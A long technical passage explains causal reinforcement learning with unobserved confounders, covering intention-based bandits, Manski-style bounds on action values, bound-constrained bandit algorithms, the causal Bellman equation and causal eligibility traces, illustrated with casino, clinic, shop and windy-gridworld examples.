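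The physician in this example chooses treatments very badly. Under the physician's choices, the patient is healthy after 25% of visits with a low steroid level and 15% of visits with a high one. Doing the opposite of what the physician intends would raise these figures to 85% and 75%. A learner that observes only the steroid level gets 55% and 45% whichever treatment it picks, and can do only slightly better by steering the patient towards low levels.

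To use the physician's judgement, the learner adds the intended action i to the state. The Bellman equation becomes

Q∗(s, i, x) = E[Y_x | s, i] + γ Σ_s′,i′ P_x(s′, i′ | s, i) max_x′ Q∗(s′, i′, x′)

where P_x gives the probabilities of the next state and the next intention if the learner takes x after noting s and i. In a confounded Markov decision process with fresh draws, the pair (s, i) satisfies the Markov assumption, so standard algorithms work without further changes. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy of this kind is at least as good as the best policy that uses only s, and that the two are equally good without confounding.

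*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), a later paper on the same clinic, reports the average reward per episode when the learner starts without a model of the environment. The physician earned 19.2, random treatment 49.2 and a learner that ignored the physician 50.2. A learner that took the physician's intentions into account earned 79.3. It needed about 25 episodes to find its policy, or two if it began with 5,000 samples from the physician's past decisions.

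A bad track record is therefore no reason to remove a human decision maker, whose choices may still depend on something the learner can't see. The paper proves that if those choices depend only on variables the learner also observes, the learner can do equally well without the human. In the opposite example from 2016, "Capable Agent", the physician already makes the best possible choices. A standard algorithm that replaces the physician discards those choices and does no better than chance.

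Asking a physician at every visit is expensive, so the 2022 paper also limits how often the learner may ask. In its planning experiment, the total reward was 12,162 with no advice and 19,650 with advice at every step. When advice was allowed at most 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, the total reward was 13,023, 15,580 and 18,736, respectively. The benefit rose roughly in proportion to the amount of advice, which suggests that advice was not especially valuable at any particular visits in this clinic.

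Adding the intention to the state doesn't always preserve the Markov assumption. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a case where a hidden variable influences both the current state and the physician's intention. Earlier visits then contain clues about that variable that affect how the learner should interpret the intention. The learner has to treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, with the intention as an extra observation.

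### Objections and limits

In the published NIPS reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one reviewer argued that if the player's intention can be measured, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some relevant information before each choice. In their published reply, the authors agreed that contextual algorithms can solve it. This fits the simulation results, in which an ordinary algorithm that received the inclination as context already removed over 90% of the regret in the greedy casino. The authors saw their contribution as distinguishing the intended action from the executed one and using this distinction to learn from records.

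The same reviewer thought it a strong assumption that anyone can measure the intention before the action. The authors replied that one can interrupt a reasoning agent just before it acts and treat its choice as the intention. This seems plausible for a physician entering a prescription into a computer, but much less so for a driver braking in a split second. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) treats this as a question of which experiments are possible. An ordinary experiment replaces the natural action, whereas this experiment has to change the action that reaches the patient while still letting the learner see the original choice. Some counterfactual averages are well defined even though no available experiment can measure them.

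Another reviewer asked what happens if the inclination is unrelated to the payoff. The method still finds the best action eventually, but it learns more slowly because it divides its trials among more categories. With four actions, it must estimate 16 averages instead of four. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) makes a similar point about computation and looks for conditions on the causal diagram under which the extra search could help.

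The reviewers also complained that the experiments used only toy examples, and this applies to the later papers too. Their hidden variables are a few coin flips, and their payoffs are designed so that the inclination is highly informative. They show that ignoring an inclination can reduce the payoff, but not how often it does so in real clinics.

The inclination must also keep responding to U in the same way. Suppose a gambler in the two-machine casino plays the "other" machine for so long that it becomes their first impulse. If they keep opposing their impulses, they return to the original machine and win 15% of the time. If practice instead makes the impulse independent of drink and lights, the gambler wins 30% of the time on either machine, whatever the inclination, and the advantage is gone. A learner that keeps updating its estimates can recover from the first change but not from the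 second. Similarly, a physician who expects to be overruled might put less thought into the initial choice.

When they use old records, Forney and colleagues assume that the people in them are interchangeable with the agent now deciding. If other gamblers respond differently to drink and lights, the agent should not start from their results. A program that chooses actions from the recorded state and a random number has no inclination that depends on U, so it has to use the inclination of a person or another system that responds to U.

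One can also try to identify U rather than use the intention as a clue to it. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes showing decision makers pairs of cases, one treated and one untreated, and asking why they decided differently. A physician who knows more than the records show is likely to mention something the records leave out. Researchers could then start measuring that variable, which would help even a learner that never works alongside the physician.

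## What the records can prove about a single decision

Many learners have only old records and cannot ask the decision makers what they intended. Such records usually don't determine an action's value, but they do limit it. Consider again the weighted average behind the bias formula:

E[Y | do(x)] = P(x) · E[Y | x] + P(X ≠ x) · E[Y_x | X ≠ x]

The learner can compute everything here except the last factor, an average of rewards that nobody received. If every reward lies between known limits a and b, this average does too. Substituting first a and then b gives a lower and an upper bound:

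P(x)E[Y | x] + P(X ≠ x)a ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x)E[Y | x] + P(X ≠ x)b

These bounds go back to *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* by the economist Charles Manski (1989). Bareinboim and colleagues call them natural bounds and also credit work by James Robins from the same year. If there are several states, the bounds hold within each one, with P(x | s) in place of P(x).

In the two-action example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the actor took each action half the time. Action 1 had a recorded average of 0.9, so its true average is at least 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and at most 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. Action 0 had a recorded average of 0.6, so its true average is between 0.30 and 0.80. The correct values, 0.5 and 0.6, lie inside these intervals. The interval for action 1 also contains 0.9, its value in the second model that fits the same records.

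When rewards are either 0 or 1, we can find the bounds on the average reward of action x by counting. The lower bound is the share of all records in which somebody took x and got a reward of 1, and the upper bound is one minus the share in which somebody took x and got 0. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, derive this result for two actions by sorting all occasions into eight types. Each type combines the action taken with one of four ways the reward could depend on the action: always 1, always 0, equal to the action, or the opposite of the action. They then find the mixtures of types that match the records and give an action the lowest or highest possible average reward.

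Without further assumptions or data, no method can narrow the bounds, because every value between them is consistent with the records. The unknown averages for the two actions also come from different rounds, so any value in one interval is compatible with any value in the other. For example, action 1 could be worth 0.45 and action 0 worth 0.80, or action 1 could be worth 0.95 and action 0 worth 0.30.

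### How wide the bounds are

The upper and lower bounds differ by (b − a)P(X ≠ x). With rewards between 0 and 1, this gap is 0.01 for an action the behaviour policy took 99% of the time and 0.99 for one it took 1% of the time. The records therefore barely narrow the range of possible expected rewards for rare actions.

Azizi, Boeken and colleagues point out in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* (2024) that the widths of the bounds for K actions always add up to (K − 1)(b − a). Tight bounds on one action therefore mean loose bounds on the others. With ten actions, the average width is 90% of the possible range, regardless of how often the behaviour policy chose each one.

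More records do not narrow the interval. After 10,000 rounds of the two-action game, the standard error of action 1's lower bound is only 0.005, but the interval is still 0.5 wide. It would be just as wide if the actor had chosen actions by flipping a coin. Narrower bounds require extra assumptions, such as the sensitivity models in a later section, which limit how strongly the hidden variable can influence the action.

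The width also depends on the limits a and b. Manski (1992) notes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* that if rewards have no known limits, the records don't restrict an action's average reward at all. They can still restrict its median if the behaviour policy took the action more than half of the time. If it took x 80% of the time, the median of Y_x over all occasions must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the recorded rewards for x, however extreme the missing rewards are.

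Manski also asks why nobody had published such simple bounds earlier. One of his explanations is that social scientists were fixated on finding a single number and assumed that bounds would be hard to estimate and uninformative.

### Why the bounds cannot rank two actions

To prove that action x is better than action x′, a learner would need the lower bound L(x) to exceed the upper bound U(x′). The difference between them is

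L(x) − U(x′) = P(x)E[Y | x] + (1 − P(x))a − P(x′)E[Y | x′] − (1 − P(x′))b

This is largest when x earned b every time in the records and x′ earned a every time. Substituting those values gives

L(x) − U(x′) ≤ (P(x) + P(x′) − 1)(b − a)

The two propensities are shares of the same records, so they add to at most 1 and the right side is never positive. In the extreme case, the behaviour policy took only x and x′, x always earned the maximum, and x′ always earned the minimum. The two bounds are then equal, and the learner can conclude that x is at least as good as x′, but not that it is better.

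We can reach the same conclusion without algebra. Suppose the actions have no effect, and a hidden variable determines both the reward and the action. A model like this can reproduce any set of records about a single decision. For the two-action example, the hidden variable would need three values:

- In 45% of rounds, the actor takes action 1 and the reward is 1.
- In 5% of rounds, the actor takes action 1 and the reward is 0.
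- In 50% of rounds, the actor takes action 0 and the reward is 0.6.

In this model, both actions are worth 0.75, the actor's overall average. The second shop, where orders did not affect profit, was an example of this kind of model. Since such a model always fits the records, they can't prove that one action is better than another.

Manski states the result for two treatments as a bound on their difference. Before seeing any data, we know only that the difference lies between −(b − a) and b − a. The records halve the width of this range, but the narrower range always includes zero. In the two-action example, the value of action 1 minus that of action 0 lies between −0.35 and 0.65, and the true difference is −0.1.

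In the no-effect model, every fixed action earns exactly what the behaviour policy earned, so no action's lower bound can exceed the behaviour policy's average. The records therefore can't prove that always taking the same action would earn more than the original decision maker did. In the example, the lower bounds are 0.45 and 0.30, and the behaviour policy's average is 0.75.

### Choosing an action anyway

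To choose an action, a learner needs a rule for comparing intervals. The worst-case rule, or maximin, selects the action with the highest lower bound. Another common rule, minimax regret, selects the action with the smallest maximum regret, which is the largest amount by which another action could turn out to be better.

In the two-action example, both rules choose action 1 because it has the larger lower bound (0.45, compared with 0.30 for action 0) and the smaller maximum regret (0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35, compared with 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65). Yet action 0 is better by 0.1. Choosing action 1 does guarantee an average reward of at least 0.45, but that doesn't make it the right choice.

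The rules can also give different results. In the shop, the manager took the better action on only one day in ten, and both actions had a recorded average of 0.1. The table compares the two examples and includes only the same day's profit for the shop.

| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound | Maximum regret | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action example, action 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
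| Two-action example, action 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Shop, better action | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Shop, worse action | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

In the shop, the worst-case rule chooses the worse action because that action's lower bound is 0.09, while the better action's is 0.01. The minimax-regret rule chooses the better action, whose regret is at most 0.18. The worst-case rule tends to favour actions that the behaviour policy took often, such as the worse action here, which the manager usually took, because it counts missing rewards as the minimum.

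Neither rule is correct in general. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) compares them with an optimistic rule that takes the action with the highest upper bound, and concludes that no universal concept of optimality exists for such problems. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) adds that several rules can each minimise the maximum regret, and that if both actions could be arbitrarily bad, the worst-case rule typically doesn't favour either one.

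A learner that makes many decisions can also divide them between the actions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a formula from a 2009 paper by Manski for the division with the smallest maximum regret. For two actions A and B with overlapping intervals, the share of decisions that should go to B is

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

In the two-action example, this assigns 35% of decisions to action 0 and 65% to action 1. If action 0 is better by as much as 0.35, the learner loses 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.23 per decision. If action 1 is better by as much as 0.65, it loses 0.35 × 0.65, the same amount. Dividing the decisions therefore reduces the maximum regret from 0.35 to about 0.23. The learner's actual loss is 0.065 per decision, because action 0 is better by 0.1 and the learner takes action 1 in 65% of decisions.

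The best way to divide decisions between actions depends on how we measure regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret, so large losses count for more. Under this measure, the best rule always divides the decisions, however narrow the bounds are.

### Starting trials with an upper bound

The bounds become more useful once the learner can try actions itself. Suppose the behaviour policy took some action 70% of the time, with an average reward of 0.2. The upper bound on that action's value is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44. The records can't show that any other action is worth more than 0.44, but trials can. If another action averages 0.6 over 50 trials, its standard error is about 0.07, so it is probably worth more than 0.44. The learner can then drop the first action without trying it.

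Zhang and Bareinboim build this idea into a bandit algorithm. They start from an existing method, kl-UCB, which gives each action an optimistic score and takes the action with the highest one. The score is the highest average reward that is still plausible given the action's trials so far, so actions with few trials tend to have high scores. To decide what is plausible, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily trials can distinguish a success rate of p from one of q:

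KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The new version, B-kl-UCB, takes the bounds from the records and works as follows:

1. Drop any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound.
2. Take each remaining action once.
3. Before each later trial t, compute the score for every action x. This is the largest μ for which N · KL(m, μ) ≤ log t + 3 log log t, where N is the number of trials of x so far and m is their average reward.
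4. If a score is higher than the action's upper bound from the records, lower it to that bound.
5. Take the action with the highest score.

The proof above implies that the first step never removes anything if the bounds come from one behaviour policy's confounded records. The step matters for other kinds of data that the paper considers.

The main theorem gives an upper bound on the average number of times the algorithm takes a worse action x in T trials. The true average reward is μ_x for action x and μ∗ for the best action.

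| Upper bound of action x | Limit on the number of times the algorithm takes x |
|---|---|
| Below another action's lower bound | 0 |
| Above that level but below μ∗ | 4 + 4e log log T |
| μ∗ or higher | log T / KL(μ_x, μ∗), plus a smaller term |

The second row holds because the score of x can never reach μ∗ if its upper bound is below μ∗. After the first round of trials, the algorithm takes x only if the best action's own score has fallen below its true average, which requires an unlucky run of trials. The limit grows with log log T, which is about 2.1 for 5,000 trials and 2.7 for five million.

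In the third row, the limit is essentially the same as for ordinary kl-UCB. Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that if the upper bound of x is above μ∗, no algorithm that performs reasonably well on every problem can improve on the log T term in the long run. In the two-action example, both upper bounds are above 0.6, so the learner still needs several hundred trials even with the records. In the shop, the records help because the worse action's upper bound is 0.19, well below the 0.82 that the better action earns.

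The paper's simulations ran for 5,000 trials and used 5,000 records from another agent, with results averaged over 200 repetitions. They covered three kinds of records. In the first, the other agent's actions were confounded. In the second, the other agent had experimented with a variable that influences the learner's action. In the third, the other agent had experimented with the action itself, while the learner could control only the variable that influences it. The table gives the total regret.

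| Kind of records | Bounds on the two actions | True averages | kl-UCB without records | B-kl-UCB | kl-UCB treating records as its own trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded actions | 0.03–0.76 and 0.21–0.51 | 0.66 and 0.36 | 17.97 | 0.47 | 1,499.70 |
| Experiment on the influencing variable | 0.48–0.61 and 0.70–0.83 | 0.58 and 0.74 | 25.94 | 0.00 | 799.84 |
| Experiment on the action | 0–0.61 for both | 0.20 and 0.40 | 22.51 | 23.70 | 999.80 |

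In the first row, each worse choice adds 0.3 to the regret, so B-kl-UCB, with a regret of 0.47, took the worse action less than twice on average. A learner without records took it about 60 times. The learner that treated the records as its own trials took the worse action almost every time. In the second row, the intervals don't overlap, so the algorithm could drop the worse action before the first trial. In the third row, the bounds were the same for both actions and gave no advantage.

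Zhang and Bareinboim also adapted Thompson sampling by redrawing each sampled value until it falls within the bounds. In the first task, this reduced regret from 8.14 to 1.14. They left proving a regret guarantee for this version as an open problem.

A newer algorithm from Bareinboim and colleagues, UCB⁺, uses a simpler formula for the optimistic score and keeps it between the lower and upper bounds. If Δ_x is the difference in average reward between the best action and action x, its total regret after T trials is at most

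8 Σ log(T)/Δ_x + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_x

The first sum covers only the worse actions whose upper bounds are at least as high as the best action's average, while the second covers all worse actions. If no worse action has an upper bound that high, the limit does not grow with T. In that case, with 10,000 trials and two actions whose averages differ by 0.3, the limit falls from about 247 to about 1.3.

They test UCB⁺ on the two treatments from the earlier example, in which treatment 0 cures 40% of patients but cured none of the recorded patients who received it. When treatment 1 cures 10%, its upper bound is 0.3, and UCB⁺ settles on treatment 0 almost immediately. When treatment 1 cures 30%, its upper bound is 0.5, and UCB⁺ performs about the same as a learner without records. In both cases, a learner that mixed 5,000 records with its own trials did worst. In the 30% case, it had not fully corrected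 its estimates after 10,000 trials, because about 1,000 recorded failures of treatment 0 lowered its average estimate for that treatment.

These guarantees assume that the bounds are correct, but the learner estimates them from a finite number of records. If an estimated upper bound is too low, the algorithm may neglect the best action indefinitely. With few records, it would be safer to widen the bounds to allow for sampling error. The hidden variable must also be as common during the trials as it was in the records. If doctors recorded their decisions during an epidemic, the bounds may not hold for patients treated after it.

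### Records from more than one decision maker

The proof that the bounds cannot rank two actions assumes that all the records come from one behaviour policy. Suppose instead that two actors play the two-action game, and the learner knows which actor produced each record. The first takes action 1 in every round with U = 1 and in 90% of rounds with U = 0, so it takes action 1 in 95% of all rounds. The second takes action 0 in 95% of rounds.

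The first actor's records put the value of action 1 between 0.50 and 0.55, and the second actor's put the value of action 0 between 0.57 and 0.62. Action 0 must therefore be better, even though the first actor's records are confounded and average about 0.53 for action 1 only because that actor rarely did anything else. The two propensities now come from different sets of records, so the earlier limit of 1 on their sum does not apply, and they add up to 1.9.

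Azizi and colleagues combine records in this way, taking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound for each action. In a two-action example, they prove that two suitable behaviour policies can make the total width as small as desired. The policies have to favour different actions, so at least one may earn much less than it could. Records from several experts who make similar choices would help less.

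The paper applies the combined bounds to problems with several steps, using similar limits on the transitions. Its algorithm is based on posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling from single actions to whole environments. At the start of each episode, the learner draws a possible environment from a probability distribution, follows the best policy for it, and updates the distribution with what it observes. The paper's version rejects any environment that violates the bounds.

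Azizi and colleagues tested this in three small environments, including a chain of three positions where a hidden switch sometimes reverses the effects of "left" and "right". Each behaviour policy supplied 50,000 recorded transitions. The bounds reduced regret in all three, mostly in the first few episodes. Adding records from a second policy that chose actions differently helped more than adding records from a second near-optimal policy. In the chain, the bounds from the two contrasting policies were tight enough to identify the best policy before the learner had taken any actions.

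The experiments used only five random seeds per environment, and the paper does not prove how much tighter bounds reduce regret. Its regret guarantee covers only the case where the bounds are uninformative, in which the algorithm is the same as ordinary posterior sampling.

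## Bounds over many steps: the causal Bellman equation

In a sequence of decisions, an action earns a reward and also changes the state in which the learner makes its next decision. The Bellman equation uses both the reward R(s, x) and the transition probability T(s, x, s′), and confounded records don't determine either one. The natural bounds limit the reward, and bounds of the same kind limit the transition probabilities. Together, they limit the value of a whole policy.

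### Bounds on the next state

Let p stand for the propensity P(x | s). In a share p of the records from state s, the behaviour policy took x, and we can see which state came next. In the remaining share, 1 − p, it took another action, and x might have led anywhere. This gives

p · P(s′ | s, x) ≤ T(s, x, s′) ≤ p · P(s′ | s, x) + (1 − p)

One example is Zhang and Bareinboim's windy gridworld, a board with three rows of three squares. The agent starts in the top-left corner, and its goal is the middle square of the bottom row. It can step in four directions or stay put. There is no wind 60% of the time, and the wind blows in each of the four directions 10% of the time. In the top-left corner, the behaviour policy steps right if the wind blows north or south and steps down otherwise, so it steps down 80% of the time.

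| Next square after a step down | Share in the records | Bounds | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the left column | 87.5% | 70–90% | 70% |
| Centre | 12.5% | 10–30% | 10% |
| Bottom-left corner | 0% | 0–20% | 10% |
| Top-left corner (no movement) | 0% | 0–20% | 10% |

A step down reaches the bottom-left corner only in a south wind, but the behaviour policy steps right in that wind. The records therefore never include this outcome, although a learner that cannot sense the wind would experience it one time in ten.

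The four lower bounds add up to 80%. The other 20% could go to any square or be divided among several. We find the lowest possible value of stepping down by assigning all of that 20% to the square with the lowest value, and the highest possible value by assigning it all to the square with the highest.

### Deriving the equation

For a fixed policy π, the value of taking action x in state s is

Q_π(s, x) = R(s, x) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, x, s′) V_π(s′)

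We can split the right side according to what the behaviour policy did. In the share p of cases where it took x, the records give the average reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the other cases, the average reward is at least a, the lowest possible reward, and the average value of the next state is at least the lowest value of any state. Using these two minimums gives the causal Bellman equation for the lower bound:

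Q_low(s, x) = p · [E[Y | s, x] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, x) V_low(s′)] + (1 − p) · [a + γ min_s′ V_low(s′)]

V_low(s) is the average of Q_low(s, x) over the actions, weighted by π(x | s). For the upper bound, we replace a with the highest possible reward b, and the minimum with a maximum.

Zhang and Bareinboim also write the equation for V_low directly:

V_low(s) = Σ_x P(x | s) · {π(x | s) · [E[Y | s, x] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, x) V_low(s′)] + (1 − π(x | s)) · [a + γ min_s′ V_low(s′)]}

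Here π and P have swapped places in the worst-case term. The swap is valid because Σ π(x | s)(1 − P(x | s)) and Σ P(x | s)(1 − π(x | s)) both equal the probability that the two policies, choosing independently, choose different actions. The new form is an average over the recorded actions, so a learner can estimate it from the records one step at a time.

The best policy's value has bounds too. Li and colleagues derive the lower one in their paper on the masked Pong game by replacing the average over π with a maximum over actions:

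V∗_low(s) = max_x {p · [E[Y | s, x] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, x) V∗_low(s′)] + (1 − p) · [a + γ min_s′ V∗_low(s′)]}

The policy that takes the maximising action in every state earns at least V∗_low in the true environment, because V∗_low is what it would earn in the worst environment that fits the records. Causal DQN, from the same paper, approximates this bound with a neural network.

In their paper on reward shaping, Li and colleagues use the upper version, with b and a maximum over next states, to build potential functions. It is an upper bound on the return of any policy based on the observed state, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy that looks best under it will perform well.

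### Convergence and sharpness

Like the ordinary Bellman equation, these equations have values on both sides, and value iteration solves them. Suppose two guesses at the values differ by at most d in any state. Their averages, minimums and maximums also differ by at most d, and multiplying by the discount factor γ reduces the difference to at most γd. With repeated passes, all guesses therefore approach the same solution.

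If the first guess is a valid bound, the learner can also stop early, because putting a valid lower bound into the right side of the equation gives another valid lower bound. No policy can earn less than a/(1 − γ) in total, so the learner can use that number as the first guess for the lower bound. With a fixed number of steps and no discount, the learner sets the value after the last step to zero and works backwards once.

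Zhang and Bareinboim call the bounds sharp, meaning that they can't be narrowed using only the records and the model's assumptions. One possible environment behaves as recorded whenever the hidden noise would have made the behaviour policy take x. Otherwise, x gives the reward a and leads to the state with the lowest value. This environment produces the same records as the real one, and its hidden noise takes a fresh value at every step. A policy's value in it is exactly V_low, so any higher lower bound would be wrong there. The same construction with b and the state with the highest value attains the upper bound.

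Knowledge from outside the records can narrow the interval. The equation allows the agent in the gridworld to jump from any square to any other. A learner that knows that an action and a gust of wind together move the agent at most two squares could take the minimum over only the squares within that distance.

The version for a fixed number of steps can also be looser than necessary if the environment stays the same, because the worst next state may differ between steps. For a related model that limits the strength of confounding, *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* searches for a single worst set of transition probabilities that applies at every step. It proves that the resulting lower bound is never looser than one computed step by step.

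### The two-action game, repeated

The two-action game, repeated forever with a discount factor of 0.9, has only one state, so its transitions are certain and only its rewards are uncertain. The upper bound for action 1 is 0.95 per round, which gives V = 0.95 + 0.9V, or a discounted total of 9.5. The shop from the first section has two states, but its bounds are the same in both.

| Policy | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
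|---|---|---|---|
| Game, always action 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Game, always action 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Game, best policy | 4.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Shop, best policy | 0.9 | 8.2 | 9.1 |

Without any records, we would know only that these values lie between 0 and 10. The records rule out half of that range for the game and less than a fifth of it for the shop. These bounds are still better than the standard estimates, which were 9 for the game and 1 for the shop, with no indication that they were wrong.

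The earlier argument about actions that have no effect also applies over many steps if we let the hidden noise determine the next state as well as the reward. So no policy's lower bound can exceed the behaviour policy's value, which is 7.5 in the game and 1 in the shop.

Records from several behaviour policies can tighten the bounds. The paper on reward shaping by Li and colleagues computes an upper bound on the best value from each data set and keeps the smallest. This bound is valid but isn't always the tightest available. In the earlier example, two actors took action 1 in 95% and 5% of rounds. Each actor's records leave one action almost unrestricted, so each data set gives an upper bound of at least 9.5 on the best value. If the learner first combines the bounds for each action, the upper bound falls to 6.2, close to the true value of 6.

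### How the width grows

In a game with one state, the bounds for always taking action x differ by

(b − a)(1 − p)/(1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead the learner looks. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the lower bound on the best value rises from 4.5 to 45 and the upper bound from 9.5 to 95. The gap between the bounds grows tenfold, but so does the range of possible values, so the bounds still rule out half of that range.

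More actions also make the bounds wider relative to the range of possible values. If the behaviour policy divides its choices evenly among K actions, p is 1/K and the bounds rule out only 1/K of that range. With ten actions, γ = 0.9 and a highest recorded average of 0.9, the best value lies between 0.9 and 9.9.

Uncertainty about transitions also widens the bounds. In the earlier pair of two-state environments with matching records, a learner can infer only that action 1 leads to the rewarding state between 24% and 76% of the time. The total reward from always taking action 1 for 50 steps is therefore between 12 and 38, which includes the true totals for the two environments, 30 and 20.

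The damage is greater if one state is very bad and permanent. Suppose the rules of the two-action game allow it to end, after which every reward is 0, but no recorded game ever ended. For always taking action 1, the lower-bound equation becomes

V = 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9V) + 0.5 × 0

and the solution falls from 4.5 to about 0.82. The upper bound remains 9.5. A longer horizon no longer helps, since the lower bound stays below 0.9 for every γ below 1. In the worst case, the game ends whenever the actor would have taken the other action, so it lasts only two rounds on average. A learner that knows its actions cannot end the game can leave that state out and recover the bound of 4.5.

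Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, compute sharp bounds for the same kind of problem under a sensitivity model. Their bounds depend on a limit on the strength of the hidden variable's influence, and the analyst has to justify that limit. The causal Bellman equation needs only the range of the rewards and the fresh-draw assumption.

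### Estimating the bounds from trajectories

To solve the equation directly, a learner must first estimate the propensities, average rewards and transition probabilities for every state and action. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by adjusting its estimate of V after each recorded step. The ordinary version moves V(sₜ) a small part of the way towards the target yₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁). Eligibility traces speed up learning by recording which states came earlier in the trajectory, so that the difference between the target and V(sₜ) is also used to correct their values. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 determines how quickly the traces fade.

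*Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) extended eligibility traces to data from another policy. Importance sampling fails under hidden confounding even for a single decision. Over many steps it has a further problem, because its weights multiply along a trajectory. In the two-action game, ten recorded rounds of action 1 would get a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

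Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, the published version of their 2024 report on the gridworld, propose two algorithms without such weights. The first, C-TD(λ), or causal temporal difference, estimates bounds on V_π. After each recorded step, it does the following:

1. It multiplies every state's trace by γλ times the probability that π would have taken the previous recorded action, and then adds 1 to the trace of the current state.
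2. It computes the error δ = π(xₜ | sₜ) · [yₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)] + (1 − π(xₜ | sₜ)) · [w + γV(s∗)] − V(sₜ). For the lower bound, w is a and s∗ is the state with the lowest current estimate. For the upper bound, w is b and s∗ is the state with the highest.
3. It adds αδ times the trace to each state's value, where α is a small step size.

The error δ does not include the propensity P(x | s) because the behaviour policy already takes each action with that frequency. Averaging δ over the records gives the right side of the state-value equation minus V(s), so the average error is zero exactly when V equals the bound.

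Suppose we estimate the lower bound for always taking action 1 in the two-action game, starting from V = 0 with α = 0.1 and λ = 0. If the first record has action 1 and a reward of 1, the error is 1 and V rises to 0.1. If the next has action 0, the algorithm ignores the recorded reward and uses the minimum reward, 0. The error is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.01, and V falls to 0.099. Over many records, V settles near 4.5.

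The second algorithm, causal tree backup (C-TB(λ)), estimates bounds on Q_π and updates every action in the current state. For the recorded action, the target is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state under π. For every other action, the target is w plus the discounted value of s∗. When the learner estimates lower bounds, a record of action 1 in the two-action game therefore also counts as a worst-case observation of action 0. The trace for an action drops to zero once the previous record in the trajectory shows a different action.

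Zhang and Bareinboim prove that both algorithms converge to the bounds with probability 1 for any behaviour policy and any fixed λ. The theorem requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and updates at the end of each episode. The proof shows that, on average, each multi-step target brings two different guesses closer together, as value iteration does.

### The windy gridworld tests

In both tests, the learner had 50,000 recorded observations and λ was 0.5. It had to evaluate a policy that always moves towards the goal, whatever the wind. Each step gave a reward of −1, so only the transitions were confounded.

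The data for the first test came from the behaviour policy that senses the wind. Q-learning, one-step off-policy temporal-difference learning and ordinary eligibility traces all gave wrong values. C-TD and C-TB recovered the bounds that Zhang and Bareinboim had computed directly from the equations, which contained the true values.

In the second test, the behaviour policy ignored the wind, so there was no confounding. But it always moved to the middle column first and then down, so on the left and right sides of the board's upper half it never took the actions the learner wanted to evaluate. The standard methods divide by the propensity, which is zero for those actions, so the experimenters replaced zero with a small positive number. The resulting estimates were far from the true values, while the bounds from C-TD and C-TB again contained them.

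If the propensity p is 0 for the only action that π takes in state s, then V_low(s) = a + γ min V_low. No state can have a lower bound below this number, so s has the smallest lower bound, a/(1 − γ), which is the lowest total reward possible. The records therefore don't improve the bound on such a square. On the other squares, the two policies agree and p = 1, so the bounds are loose only because the wind may blow the agent onto a square where the policies disagree.

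The tests on a nine-square board with thousands of records per square confirm that the algorithms compute what the theorems describe. They provide little evidence about large problems, where many actions are rare and finding the worst state is difficult.

### Treatment sequences

Before the causal Bellman equation, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2019) derived bounds for a different problem, the dynamic treatment regime. This is a sequence of decision rules, one for each stage of a patient's care, and each rule may use everything recorded so far. There are only a few stages, the Markov assumption isn't required, and the hidden variable may persist across stages.

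Bareinboim and colleagues restate the bounds. For the first treatment, they are the transition bounds given above. To find the average reward Y, between 0 and 1, after treatments x₁ and x₂ for patients with states s₁ and s₂, the learner first computes

G = P(s₁, x₁, s₂) + P(s₁) − P(s₁, x₁)

G is the largest possible share of patients who would have had states s₁ and s₂ if everybody had received x₁. It includes the patients who did receive x₁ and reached s₂, plus everyone with state s₁ who received another treatment and might have reached s₂ on x₁. With w = P(s₁, x₁, s₂, x₂)/G and m the recorded average reward for this sequence, the bounds are

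w · m ≤ E[Y | s₁, s₂, do(x₁, x₂)] ≤ 1 − w · (1 − m)

Longer sequences repeat the calculation of G at each stage. Only patients whose whole treatment history matches count towards w, so it shrinks quickly.

In a two-stage example, physicians gave treatment 1 to about 98% of the patients whose first state was 1. For these patients, the probability of moving to state 0 after treatment 1 is between 0.419 and 0.434, and the true value is 0.426. For treatment 0, which few of them received, the bounds are 0.007 and 0.992. At the second stage, even one of the narrower intervals runs from 0.40 to 0.89.

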